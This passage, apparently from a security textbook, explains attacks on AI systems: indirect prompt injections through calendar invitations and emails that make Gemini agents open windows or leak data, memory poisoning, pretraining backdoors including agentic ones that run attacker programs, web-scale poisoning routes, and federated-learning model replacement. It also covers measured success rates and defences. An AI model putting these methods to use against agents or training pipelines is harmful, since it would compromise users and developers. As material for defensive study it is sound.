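Suppose a clerk at the bank asks an agent that can make payments to summarise the morning's emails. An attacker has sent an email that opens with an ordinary enquiry and later includes an instruction for any AI assistant to pay a certain account. The agent's software searches the mailbox and inserts the matching emails into the model's sequence, a step called retrieval. The model then processes the clerk's request and the attacker's instruction together. If the instruction influences the model enough, the response contains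 a tool call for the payment, and the software runs it.

Every component has worked as its developers built it. The parameters are unchanged, and the model itself produced the tool call, so neither a check of the weights nor encryption between the model and the agent would reveal a problem. (An attacker who alters a tool call after the model has produced it is working at the output level.)

People have already planted such text outside the laboratory, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* cites work that found injections on publicly accessible web pages. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an indirect injection could leak data without the user doing anything. Such a leak harms confidentiality, but the attacker causes it by making the model act against its owner's intentions.

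### Calendar invitations that opened windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) traced such an attack from start to finish on Google's Gemini assistants (the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant). The attacker knew the victim's email address but had no access to the model's parameters, no special hardware and no expertise in attacking machine learning. The attacker planted instructions in the titles of calendar invitations, the subject lines of emails and shared files.

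A Gemini assistant has an orchestrator, a language model that plans the work and hands parts of it to specialised agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and other services. Google had tried to isolate these agents by keeping each one's working context private and letting only the orchestrator start another agent, so the calendar agent could not operate a window. But that agent had to return the titles of the user's events to the orchestrator, including one the attacker had written.

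The attack on home devices took two exchanges. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events, and the calendar agent fetched the list, which brought the title of the attacker's event into the orchestrator's context with the others. The title contained an instruction to use the Google Home agent when the user next typed a common courtesy. When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the events, the orchestrator called the Home agent. In separate demonstrations, the attack opened the windows of an apartment, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights.

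Nassi and colleagues used similar invitations and emails to delete a calendar event, start a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video, and send meeting titles to a server they controlled. They count 14 scenarios. For one, disinformation planted in Gemini's long-term memory, they rely on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. They say attackers could build another, a worm that mails itself to the victim's contacts, from the email theft.

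They rated each scenario by impact and likelihood, on a scale adapted from a car-security standard. They rated opening the windows as critical, because an attacker could then take pictures of the victim at home, and controlling the boiler and lights as high. The paper reports that 73% of the threats were high or above, but its individual ratings put 10 of the 14 scenarios, or 71%, in that range. Counting the video-streaming attack twice, once by invitation and once by email, would give 73%.

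Nassi and colleagues ran all their tests on their own accounts and reported no success rates, so the study shows that the attack worked but not how often it would. Success also depends on the victim's calendar settings, since users can restrict automatic entries to invitations from known senders. That keeps out strangers but not a colleague or a former friend.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement that June, it listed its new defences: confirmation requests before sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It had tested them by rerunning the original prompts and many variations. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on its products.

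Nassi and colleagues estimated that a comparable set of defences would reduce the worst risks from critical to medium. They used their own judgement to score the difficulty of a successful attack from 0 to 3 on each of six factors. The average was 1.17, and anything below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". One more point on any factor would have raised the average to 1.33, which counts as "moderately likely", and the worst risks to high.

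### Injections that stay in memory

An injected instruction usually lasts only as long as the session whose context contains it. An instruction in a calendar entry can last longer, because the assistant may read the entry again whenever the user asks about events. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that this kind of persistence depends on retrieval and that the instruction may not take effect every time.

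Many assistants also have a long-term memory, a store of notes about the user that the software adds to later conversations. An attacker can poison this memory by getting a malicious note into it. According to Nassi and colleagues, this takes two stages. The injection first enters an ordinary session through an email or a shared file. It then causes the assistant to save a note, for instance that it should always recommend a particular investment. The software adds this note to later sessions, so the attacker no longer needs the original email or file. Rehberger did this to both Gemini and ChatGPT and used it to set up a channel for sending further commands.

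Like data poisoning, memory poisoning persists after the attacker loses access, but it does not change the model's parameters. The planted instruction is stored as text, so deleting that text removes it without retraining. The text is hard to notice, however, and deleting the original email does not remove it, because the assistant has already copied the email's contents into memory.

Nassi and colleagues propose preventing an assistant from updating its memory once a tool has brought in outside data. The rule does not depend on recognising malicious text. But it would also block a user's request to read an email and remember the address in it, unless the assistant may ask the user for confirmation.

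Other stores can hold injections too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* gives the example of text planted in a company's SQL database. One agent reads the record and repeats the text in a message, which a second agent may then treat as a request from a trusted colleague.

### Prompts altered on the way to the model

In all these cases, the user's own message reached the model unchanged, but a browser extension, plug-in or relay that handles the message could alter it. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can add text to a user's question but never sees or changes the reply. Many compromised components are in this position, since the model's answer may return by another route. Such an attacker also has less need to forge an answer, because the trusted model writes the false one in its usual style.

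Researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five smaller open models on 3,000 factual questions, 1,000 from each of three standard collections. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly without interference. They then added one of three things to each question: an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the topic, or an unrelated statement. They asked each altered question ten times and took the most common answer.

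| Text added to the question | Average attack success rate | Detector trained for this addition (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer wrongly | 55.3% | 95% |
| False statement about the topic | 42.9% | 87% |
| Unrelated statement | 26.3% | 89% |

The instruction worked on GPT-4o-mini 85.3% of the time and on GPT-4o about 42% of the time. Fastowski and colleagues suspect that training a model to follow instructions more closely makes it easier to corrupt this way. The false statement misled GPT-4o about 17% of the time but was the most effective addition against the two Mistral models and Phi-3.5-mini.

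The detector in the last column uses the model's uncertainty. The probabilities of the alternative tokens tend to be more evenly spread when an attack has succeeded. One measure of the spread is entropy, averaged over the T tokens of the answer:

H = −(1/T) · Σₜ Σᵢ pₜᵢ · log pₜᵢ,

where pₜᵢ is the probability of the i-th most likely token at position t, and i runs from 1 to 10. On one set of questions, the entropy of Mistral-Nemo's answers rose from 0.28 without an attack to 0.75 with the instruction and 0.48 with the unrelated statement. With the false statement it reached only 0.33, so a model that believes a planted falsehood can sound almost as certain as usual.

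For each model, Fastowski and colleagues trained detectors on entropy and two related measures. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a random attacked answer a higher suspicion score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%. The detectors did well when they only had to recognise the addition they had trained on. A general detector for all three additions averaged 59%, with a range of 52% to 64% across models.

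The 59% figure is the relevant one for users, who cannot know which attack to expect. Even the higher figures may overstate how well the detectors work. The normal examples included only correct answers, so the classifiers may partly have learned to detect wrong answers, whatever their cause. The tests also used older models and replies of one to three words.

A better model might not solve this problem. If a model receives a question followed by "answer wrongly", the input can be identical to one from a user who wants a wrong answer, perhaps for a quiz. Protection therefore has to come from the system that delivers the message to the model.

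### Success rates and the number of attempts

The success rate of an attack depends on how many tries the attacker gets. In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and 100 attempts in 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten would succeed 38% of the time and 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The lower observed rate of 63% at 100 attempts suggests that some attacks fail consistently while others succeed within a few tries.

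The success of an attack also depends on the setting. According to Anthropic figures from February 2026, reported by VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% succeeded on the first attempt when the model operated a graphical interface. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the result of a general Gray Swan test of the newer Claude Opus 5.

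| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
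| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its prompt injection tests. It adds that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) locates this weakness in text that users paste into their own messages. A pasted email comes from outside, but it appears in the user's message, where the model has learned to expect legitimate requests.

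According to Cross, OpenAI's robustness figures for GPT-6 Sol in October 2026 convert to attack success rates of 2.87% for indirect injection and 0.01% for direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-5.6, with direct attacks rarely succeeding and attacks through tools and outside content succeeding more often. The 2.87% may not be comparable to the 2.0% for Opus 5, though the figures are close. If each of 15 independent attempts had a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have a 35% chance of succeeding at least once.

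A success rate reported with a number of attempts may still be the share of individual attacks that succeeded, rather than the share of environments where at least one did. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment but reported the per-attack rate. Opus 4.5 scored 1.4% with improved safeguards, down from 8.0% for the model alone. At 1.4%, 100 attempts yield 1.4 successes on average, so the attacker could have succeeded at least once in many of the environments. Digital Applied (2026) quotes 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. This is probably also a per-attack rate, because Digital Applied's comparison figure for Opus 4.8, 2.09%, matches the rate VentureBeat gives for single attempts with safeguards on.

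Attack success rates are clearly falling, and an attacker with one target and a few tries will find it hard to succeed against the newest models. An attacker with many targets is better off, since even a low success rate can produce many victims. Nassi and colleagues point out that scaling up their attack only requires sending more invitations, and at a success rate of 0.1%, 100,000 invitations would still produce about 100 victims.

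### Defences that depend on recognising an attack

The easiest defence is to change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts of the text are trusted, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt above the user and the user above retrieved documents. Some developers place a filter in front of the model, typically a small classifier trained on known injections, or run a hidden test that an injection is likely to disturb. All of these make an injection less likely to work, but outside text can still influence the model's actions.

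In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but had tested the defences with fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose search with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Their programs proposed texts, scored the results and revised the most promising ones over many rounds. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defended systems by hand.

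| Defence against injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; prompt sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | Above 95% for both |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against injections | 96% |
| StruQ | Training against injections | Every case tested |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Filters | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Second run with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

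With fixed attacks, the rate had been as low as 1% for the two prompt changes and 2% for MetaSecAlign. On a selected subset of the tests, the human contestants together succeeded in every case and the automated search in 69%. The rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because each defence had its own test. The attackers also had ample computing power and, against the filters, saw the detector's confidence score. The rates do not apply directly to Opus 5 or GPT-6 Sol, which appeared later. However, they undermine Nassi and colleagues' assumption that getting past layered defences would take AI expertise, a cluster of processors and months of work. Nasr and colleagues' contestants often had only limited information about the system.

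Filters fail partly because an injection can work without looking like an attack. Many successful injections resembled routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless documents. Nasr and colleagues found that the filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless documents and an agent has to read 50 of them for each task, the filter will interrupt about 40% of tasks, assuming independent errors. Filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks.

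The other defences have different drawbacks. Changing the prompt adds only a few tokens. MELON roughly doubles the computation because it runs the model a second time, with a request to summarise what the tools returned, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. Training a model to disregard instructions in documents adds little computation once the model is in use, but if the training goes too far, the agent will ignore a manual even when its user asks it to follow one.

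### Designs that keep outside text from choosing actions

A developer can instead assume that injections will sometimes succeed and limit what they can do. Google's confirmation request does this. If the orchestrator tries to open a window because of a calendar entry, the user has to approve it first. The request also interrupts every legitimate action of the same kind, and a user who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

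CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program to find the supplier's latest email, extract the amount and enter it in the spreadsheet. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and returns the amount. Ordinary software runs the program. A sentence in the email telling the assistant to make a payment has no effect, because the program contains no payment and the quarantined model cannot add one.

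The email can still mislead the quarantined model about the amount, which puts the wrong number in the spreadsheet. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from, and the developer can set rules on its use, for example that an account number taken from an email may never be the destination of a payment. FIDES, a Microsoft system, tracks the flow of information for a similar purpose and blocks indirect injection deterministically, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Such a rule applies however persuasive the text is, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the injection, as long as the rule covers the action the attacker wants.

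On AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted injections, CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or limiting the available tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the resulting loss of utility as "comparatively modest". The design is least suited to tasks whose steps depend on the outside text. An agent asked to "deal with whatever this email requests" cannot write its plan before reading the email, and letting the email determine the plan would allow injected instructions to direct the agent, which CaMeL otherwise prevents.

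CaMeL's protection also depends on the request itself being genuine. If a browser extension has added a payment to the clerk's message, the privileged model will include the payment in its plan. The same can happen between agents when one agent's message repeats text from a poisoned database and the next agent plans from that message as if a user had written it.

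## Corrupting the data a model is trained on

Data poisoning changes the model's parameters, unlike text planted in an assistant's memory. The attacker does not set these parameters directly, so has to predict how the planted records will affect someone else's training run.

### Choosing records that move the parameters

This gives the attacker's problem two levels. Let C be the clean data, P the attacker's records and L the average loss. The attacker looks for

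max over P of A(θ(P)), where θ(P) = the θ that minimises L(θ; C ∪ P).

In the inner part, the victim trains the model as usual on the clean and poisoned records together. In the outer part, the attacker chooses P, and A measures how well the resulting parameters serve the attacker's goal.

Suppose the bank now screens payments with a simpler rule, which flags every amount above the midpoint between the average past legitimate payment and the average past fraud. Ninety legitimate payments average 10 and the frauds average 30, so the rule flags amounts above 20. An attacker adds ten payments of 40 labelled legitimate. The legitimate average becomes (90 × 10 + 10 × 40) / 100 = 13, the threshold becomes (13 + 30) / 2 = 21.5, and a payment of 21 passes. Seven such records would have been enough, since they raise the threshold to 21.08.

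A large network has no such formula, and testing each candidate P exactly would take a full training run. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give an approximation for small amounts of poison. If poison makes up a share ε of the data and the loss is smooth, the parameters move by about

−ε · H⁻¹ · g.

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the poison minus the gradient on the clean data, and H is the curvature of the clean loss, which measures how strongly the clean data resist a change. For the bank's average, with half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and g is 10 − 40 = −30. Poison that makes up a tenth of the legitimate records therefore moves the average by 0.1 × 30 = 3, from 10 to 13.

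### Wrong labels, honest labels and triggers

In label flipping, the attacker gives records the wrong label. Someone with access to the bank's files might mark ten new frauds of 40 as legitimate. A careful audit of the labels would find them.

In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct. The attacker makes ten real payments of 40 between accounts they own, and the bank's staff rightly record them as legitimate. The threshold still rises to 21.5, but an audit finds no errors. Attackers can do this even if they cannot choose the labels.

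The third type plants a backdoor. Suppose the bank's earlier sigmoid screen has a third input, x3, which is 1 when the payment reference contains an unusual code and 0 otherwise. Its weight starts at zero. The attacker adds some very unusual payments to new payees to the training data, all with the code and the label "legitimate". The training rule used earlier changes a weight only when its input is not zero. Since x3 is 0 in honest records, only the poisoned records change the third weight, and each one lowers it. With a step size of 0.1, and assuming that the honest records hold the other parameters in place, 17 poisoned records bring the third weight below −1. Any payment with the code then passes, and payments without it get the same scores as before.

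The amount of legitimate data matters much more for the first two attacks than for the backdoor. The threshold moves in proportion to the poison's share of the data, so if the bank had 9,000 legitimate records instead of 90, an attacker would need 1,000 false ones for the same shift. The third weight depends only on how many records carry the code, and 17 are enough whether the bank has 90 legitimate records or 9 million.

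### 250 documents for models of every size tested

Large networks use the same parameters for many different inputs, so training on clean data could in principle gradually remove a backdoor. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model means an unrealistic number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), then the largest study of its kind.

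The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, much of it from the web.) They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

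The researchers planted a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it immediately after pretraining, whereas many dangerous behaviours show up only after further training.

To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a value of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The last column below comes from charts published by Anthropic.

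| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Approximate rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

Poisoned documents made up a share of the training data more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the attack did not get weaker. With 100 poisoned documents, it failed at every model size. The attack therefore needed somewhere between 100 and 250 documents to produce this behaviour. "Near-constant" describes the number needed to pass that threshold, not the strength of the effect, which varied.

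Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two further settings. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

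In the language-switching tests, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers put many in each training batch, which counts against a strict rule. They suspect that the attack's success depends on the number of successive updates that include poison. This would fit the bank's third weight, which moves a little with each poisoned record. Continued training on clean text also slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had planted it.

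### Harmful actions need more documents

The study did not establish whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned data, or whether the backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program the attacker chose.

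They tried two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user's own request could supply. An attack counted as successful if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
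| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also scored about as well as clean models on general benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), so an ordinary quality test would not reveal the attack.

However, 0.1% of this training text was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent produced the command on only 1.4% of the tasks. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8%, so neither number is precise. Still, 2,500 documents had little effect here, though that is ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish. Models of all three sizes also trained on the same amount of text, so the study does not test whether the required number stays constant as the dataset grows.

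When an attacker tries to make a model worse in general, all the clean data counteract the poison, as they do when an attacker tries to move the bank's threshold. Halder and colleagues found that perplexity on clean text rose by roughly C·εᵃ, where ε is again the poison's share of the data. Theory that assumes a smooth loss predicts a = 2, because the parameters move in proportion to ε and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of the distance they move. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. The proposed explanation is that the data constrain some combinations of parameters only very weakly, and training stops before these settle.

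### How poison could enter a web-scale dataset

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting any chosen text into the training data, not the number of poisoned documents. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make it longer.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, had already found two ways to poison training datasets. One relies on the fact that many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought several expired domains, served no pictures from them, and over six months counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker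 could have poisoned. In a separate test on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images caused a model trained on it to misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Their second method used Wikipedia's official snapshots, which many developers train on. The snapshot program visited articles in a fixed order, so they could predict when it would reach each one to within about half an hour. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before the program reached an article would stay in the snapshot. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, without accounting for editing limits or bans. They checked two of the datasets for signs of the expired-domain attack and found none.

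*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies a cruder method, posting comments on other people's websites. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The program that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of an open training dataset. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The researchers inserted the comments into stored copies of pages instead of posting them, so spam protection on real sites could make the attack harder. Other developers' filters may also differ.

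Advertisements did not work at all. Browsers usually load them by running scripts, and Common Crawl stores pages without running scripts, so the text of the advertisements never reaches the archive.

### False claims without a trigger

An attacker who wants a model to repeat a falsehood to everyone can't use a secret phrase to keep the poisoned text separate from honest text. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a *Nature Medicine* paper from Eric Oermann's team at NYU Langone, tested this kind of attack with medical misinformation. The researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, an open collection of training text, with false medical statements. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to give harmful answers, but the usual medical benchmarks did not show the difference.

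The share is tiny, but it is about six times the share that 250 documents made up of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. A share of the whole dataset may also be the wrong measure for a single claim. The paper's supplement counts how often The Pile mentions each medical concept. Depression, strokes and blood pressure come up most, and specific drugs are among the rarest. By the arithmetic of the bank's threshold, a falsehood about a rarely mentioned drug has few accurate statements to outweigh it.

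Graf and colleagues planted opinions in training data, such as that Boeing is better than Airbus, and checked which of two opposing answers a model assigned the higher probability. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, their largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, assigned the higher probability to the attacker's answer 71.5% of the time after pretraining, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning on clean data reduced the gap between the poisoned and clean models from 19.0 points to 2.6. For the smallest model, the gap fell less, from 18.6 points to 7.4.

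Larger models kept less of the poisoned behavior here, whereas Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with model size. The trigger may explain the difference. Instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including comparisons of aircraft makers, but it may not remove a response to a trigger that never appears in the tuning data. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different training methods.

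### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and other sources. According to a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, preserved by the AI Incident Database, the network had 150 domains aimed at 49 countries, and the American Sunlight Project counted 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. A month earlier, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project had warned that the sites seemed designed to influence chatbots more than people. McKenzie Sadeghi, who led the NewsGuard report, still thinks the aim was to reach the models themselves. Researchers call this tactic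 "LLM grooming".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. A data void is a topic that reliable sources hardly cover, so a chatbot that searches for it finds whatever else is there. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

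| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's test | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim but flagged it as disinformation. The two percentages therefore measure different things. In an informal check, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) retried two of NewsGuard's questions, and ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false.

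The table shows where the network's material surfaces, but it is weaker evidence about intent. Narrow questions would also lead to these sites if someone had deliberately flooded the web with stories that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that this one does, because the sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the topic. Both explanations could also be true, since a network can seed material deliberately and succeed only where few other sources cover the topic. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, attributes some chatbot errors to data voids and others to deliberate attempts at manipulation.

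Neither test shows that anyone has poisoned a model's parameters. The chatbots could search the web, so a Pravda link in an answer may have come from a page the chatbot had retrieved. That would be an attack through the model's input, which the operator can stop by blocking the site.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched for the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl, a web archive used as training data. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, out of roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned these articles, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cut-off of December 2023. The model completed an earlier article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for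 word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so text can be in the archive without a model having absorbed it.

DFRLab nevertheless concludes that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models, which goes beyond this evidence. It also cites the 250-document study as proof that so few documents can compromise a large model's answers. But in that study, Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish after a trigger, whereas a political falsehood has to compete with all the other training data on the same subject.

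### Filters, provenance records and robust training

The obvious defence is to filter the data before training. The bank could discard any record labelled legitimate that its current rule would flag. The attacker could still get a payment of 21 through, but would need to submit 23 payments of exactly 20 instead of seven payments of 40. The filter would also discard honest large payments.

To stop a backdoor, a filter has to catch nearly every poisoned document. If 250 documents are enough and the attacker plants 25,000, a filter that catches 99% of them still lets the attack succeed. Existing filters are designed to remove low-quality text, not poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of planted comments passed, compared with 7.2% of natural ones. Having a model rewrite the training text removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Searching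 for suspicious formats may not help. Hu and colleagues got a 92.7% success rate from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose and only 3.2% from imitation chat transcripts, which are easier to spot. They also cite work in which the trigger never appears in the training data.

Provenance records show where each item came from and whether it has changed. Against the expired-domain attack, a dataset's maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short value that changes if the file does, and users can discard any image that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. However, harmless changes to an image also change its hash. In a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Hashes also only detect changes, so they offer no protection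 against a comment that was false from the start.

Wikipedia could make its snapshots harder to poison by holding each article for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Common Crawl has no such editors. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, or giving less weight to sites where anyone can post, though this would also remove useful discussions.

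Robust training limits the influence of any one record, on the assumption that some poison will get in. The bank could count every legitimate payment above 15 as 15. If no honest payment exceeds that, the ten payments of 40 raise the average only to 10.5 and the threshold to 20.25, and the bank still blocks a payment of 21. If some honest customers do make large payments, the cap distorts the average downward. Halder and colleagues analyse this trade-off. A higher cap keeps more of the information in rare honest examples but gives the poison more influence. The best setting depends on how much poison there is, which a defender seldom knows.

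A cap is less useful against a trigger, because no single record needs to stand out. If the bank halved the effect of each record on the third weight, the attacker would need about 34 records instead of 17. In tests by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text weakened the backdoor, but slowly, and a developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure whether the backdoor is gone. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can stop a harmful command even if nobody has found the poison or the trigger.

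## Changing a model's parameters during training or in its stored file

Unlike a data poisoner, an attacker who can change a model's parameters directly does not depend on somebody else's training run. They can train a malicious version in private, test it, and then replace the original with it. They may be able to do this while several parties are training a model together, or later, when people copy, adapt and compress the finished model's file.

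### Replacing a shared model in one round

Suppose 100 banks use federated learning to train a common payment screen, because they may not show each other their customers' records. In each round, a central server sends the current shared model G to a few of the banks. Each bank trains the model on its own records, which produces a local model Lᵢ, and returns the difference Lᵢ − G. The server then computes

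G′ = G + (η / n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G),

where n is the total number of participants and η is a learning rate that the server sets.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, worked out how a single participant can determine the result. The attacker trains a model X that does the ordinary task well but also contains a backdoor, and wants G′ to equal X. Once the shared model is close to its final state, the honest participants' differences mostly cancel out. Only the attacker's own term remains, so

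X ≈ G + (η / n) · (L − G).

Solving for L gives the model that the attacker should submit:

L = G + (n / η) · (X − G).

With n = 100 and η = 1, the attacker multiplies the intended change by 100, and the server's division by 100 cancels this. If the shared screen's first weight is 2 and the attacker wants 0.5, they submit 2 + 100 × (−1.5) = −148. The server computes 2 − 150/100 = 0.5. Changes from honest participants that add up to 0.2 would only move the result to 0.502.

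Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 100 participants, ten of them active in each round. One of their backdoors made the model classify cars with racing stripes as birds, so the attacker would not have to alter any image later. After one attacker took part in one round, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time without reducing accuracy on the main task. It then faded gradually as honest participants continued training. An attacker who only poisoned their own training data, without scaling up the resulting update, failed to plant a backdoor in one round.

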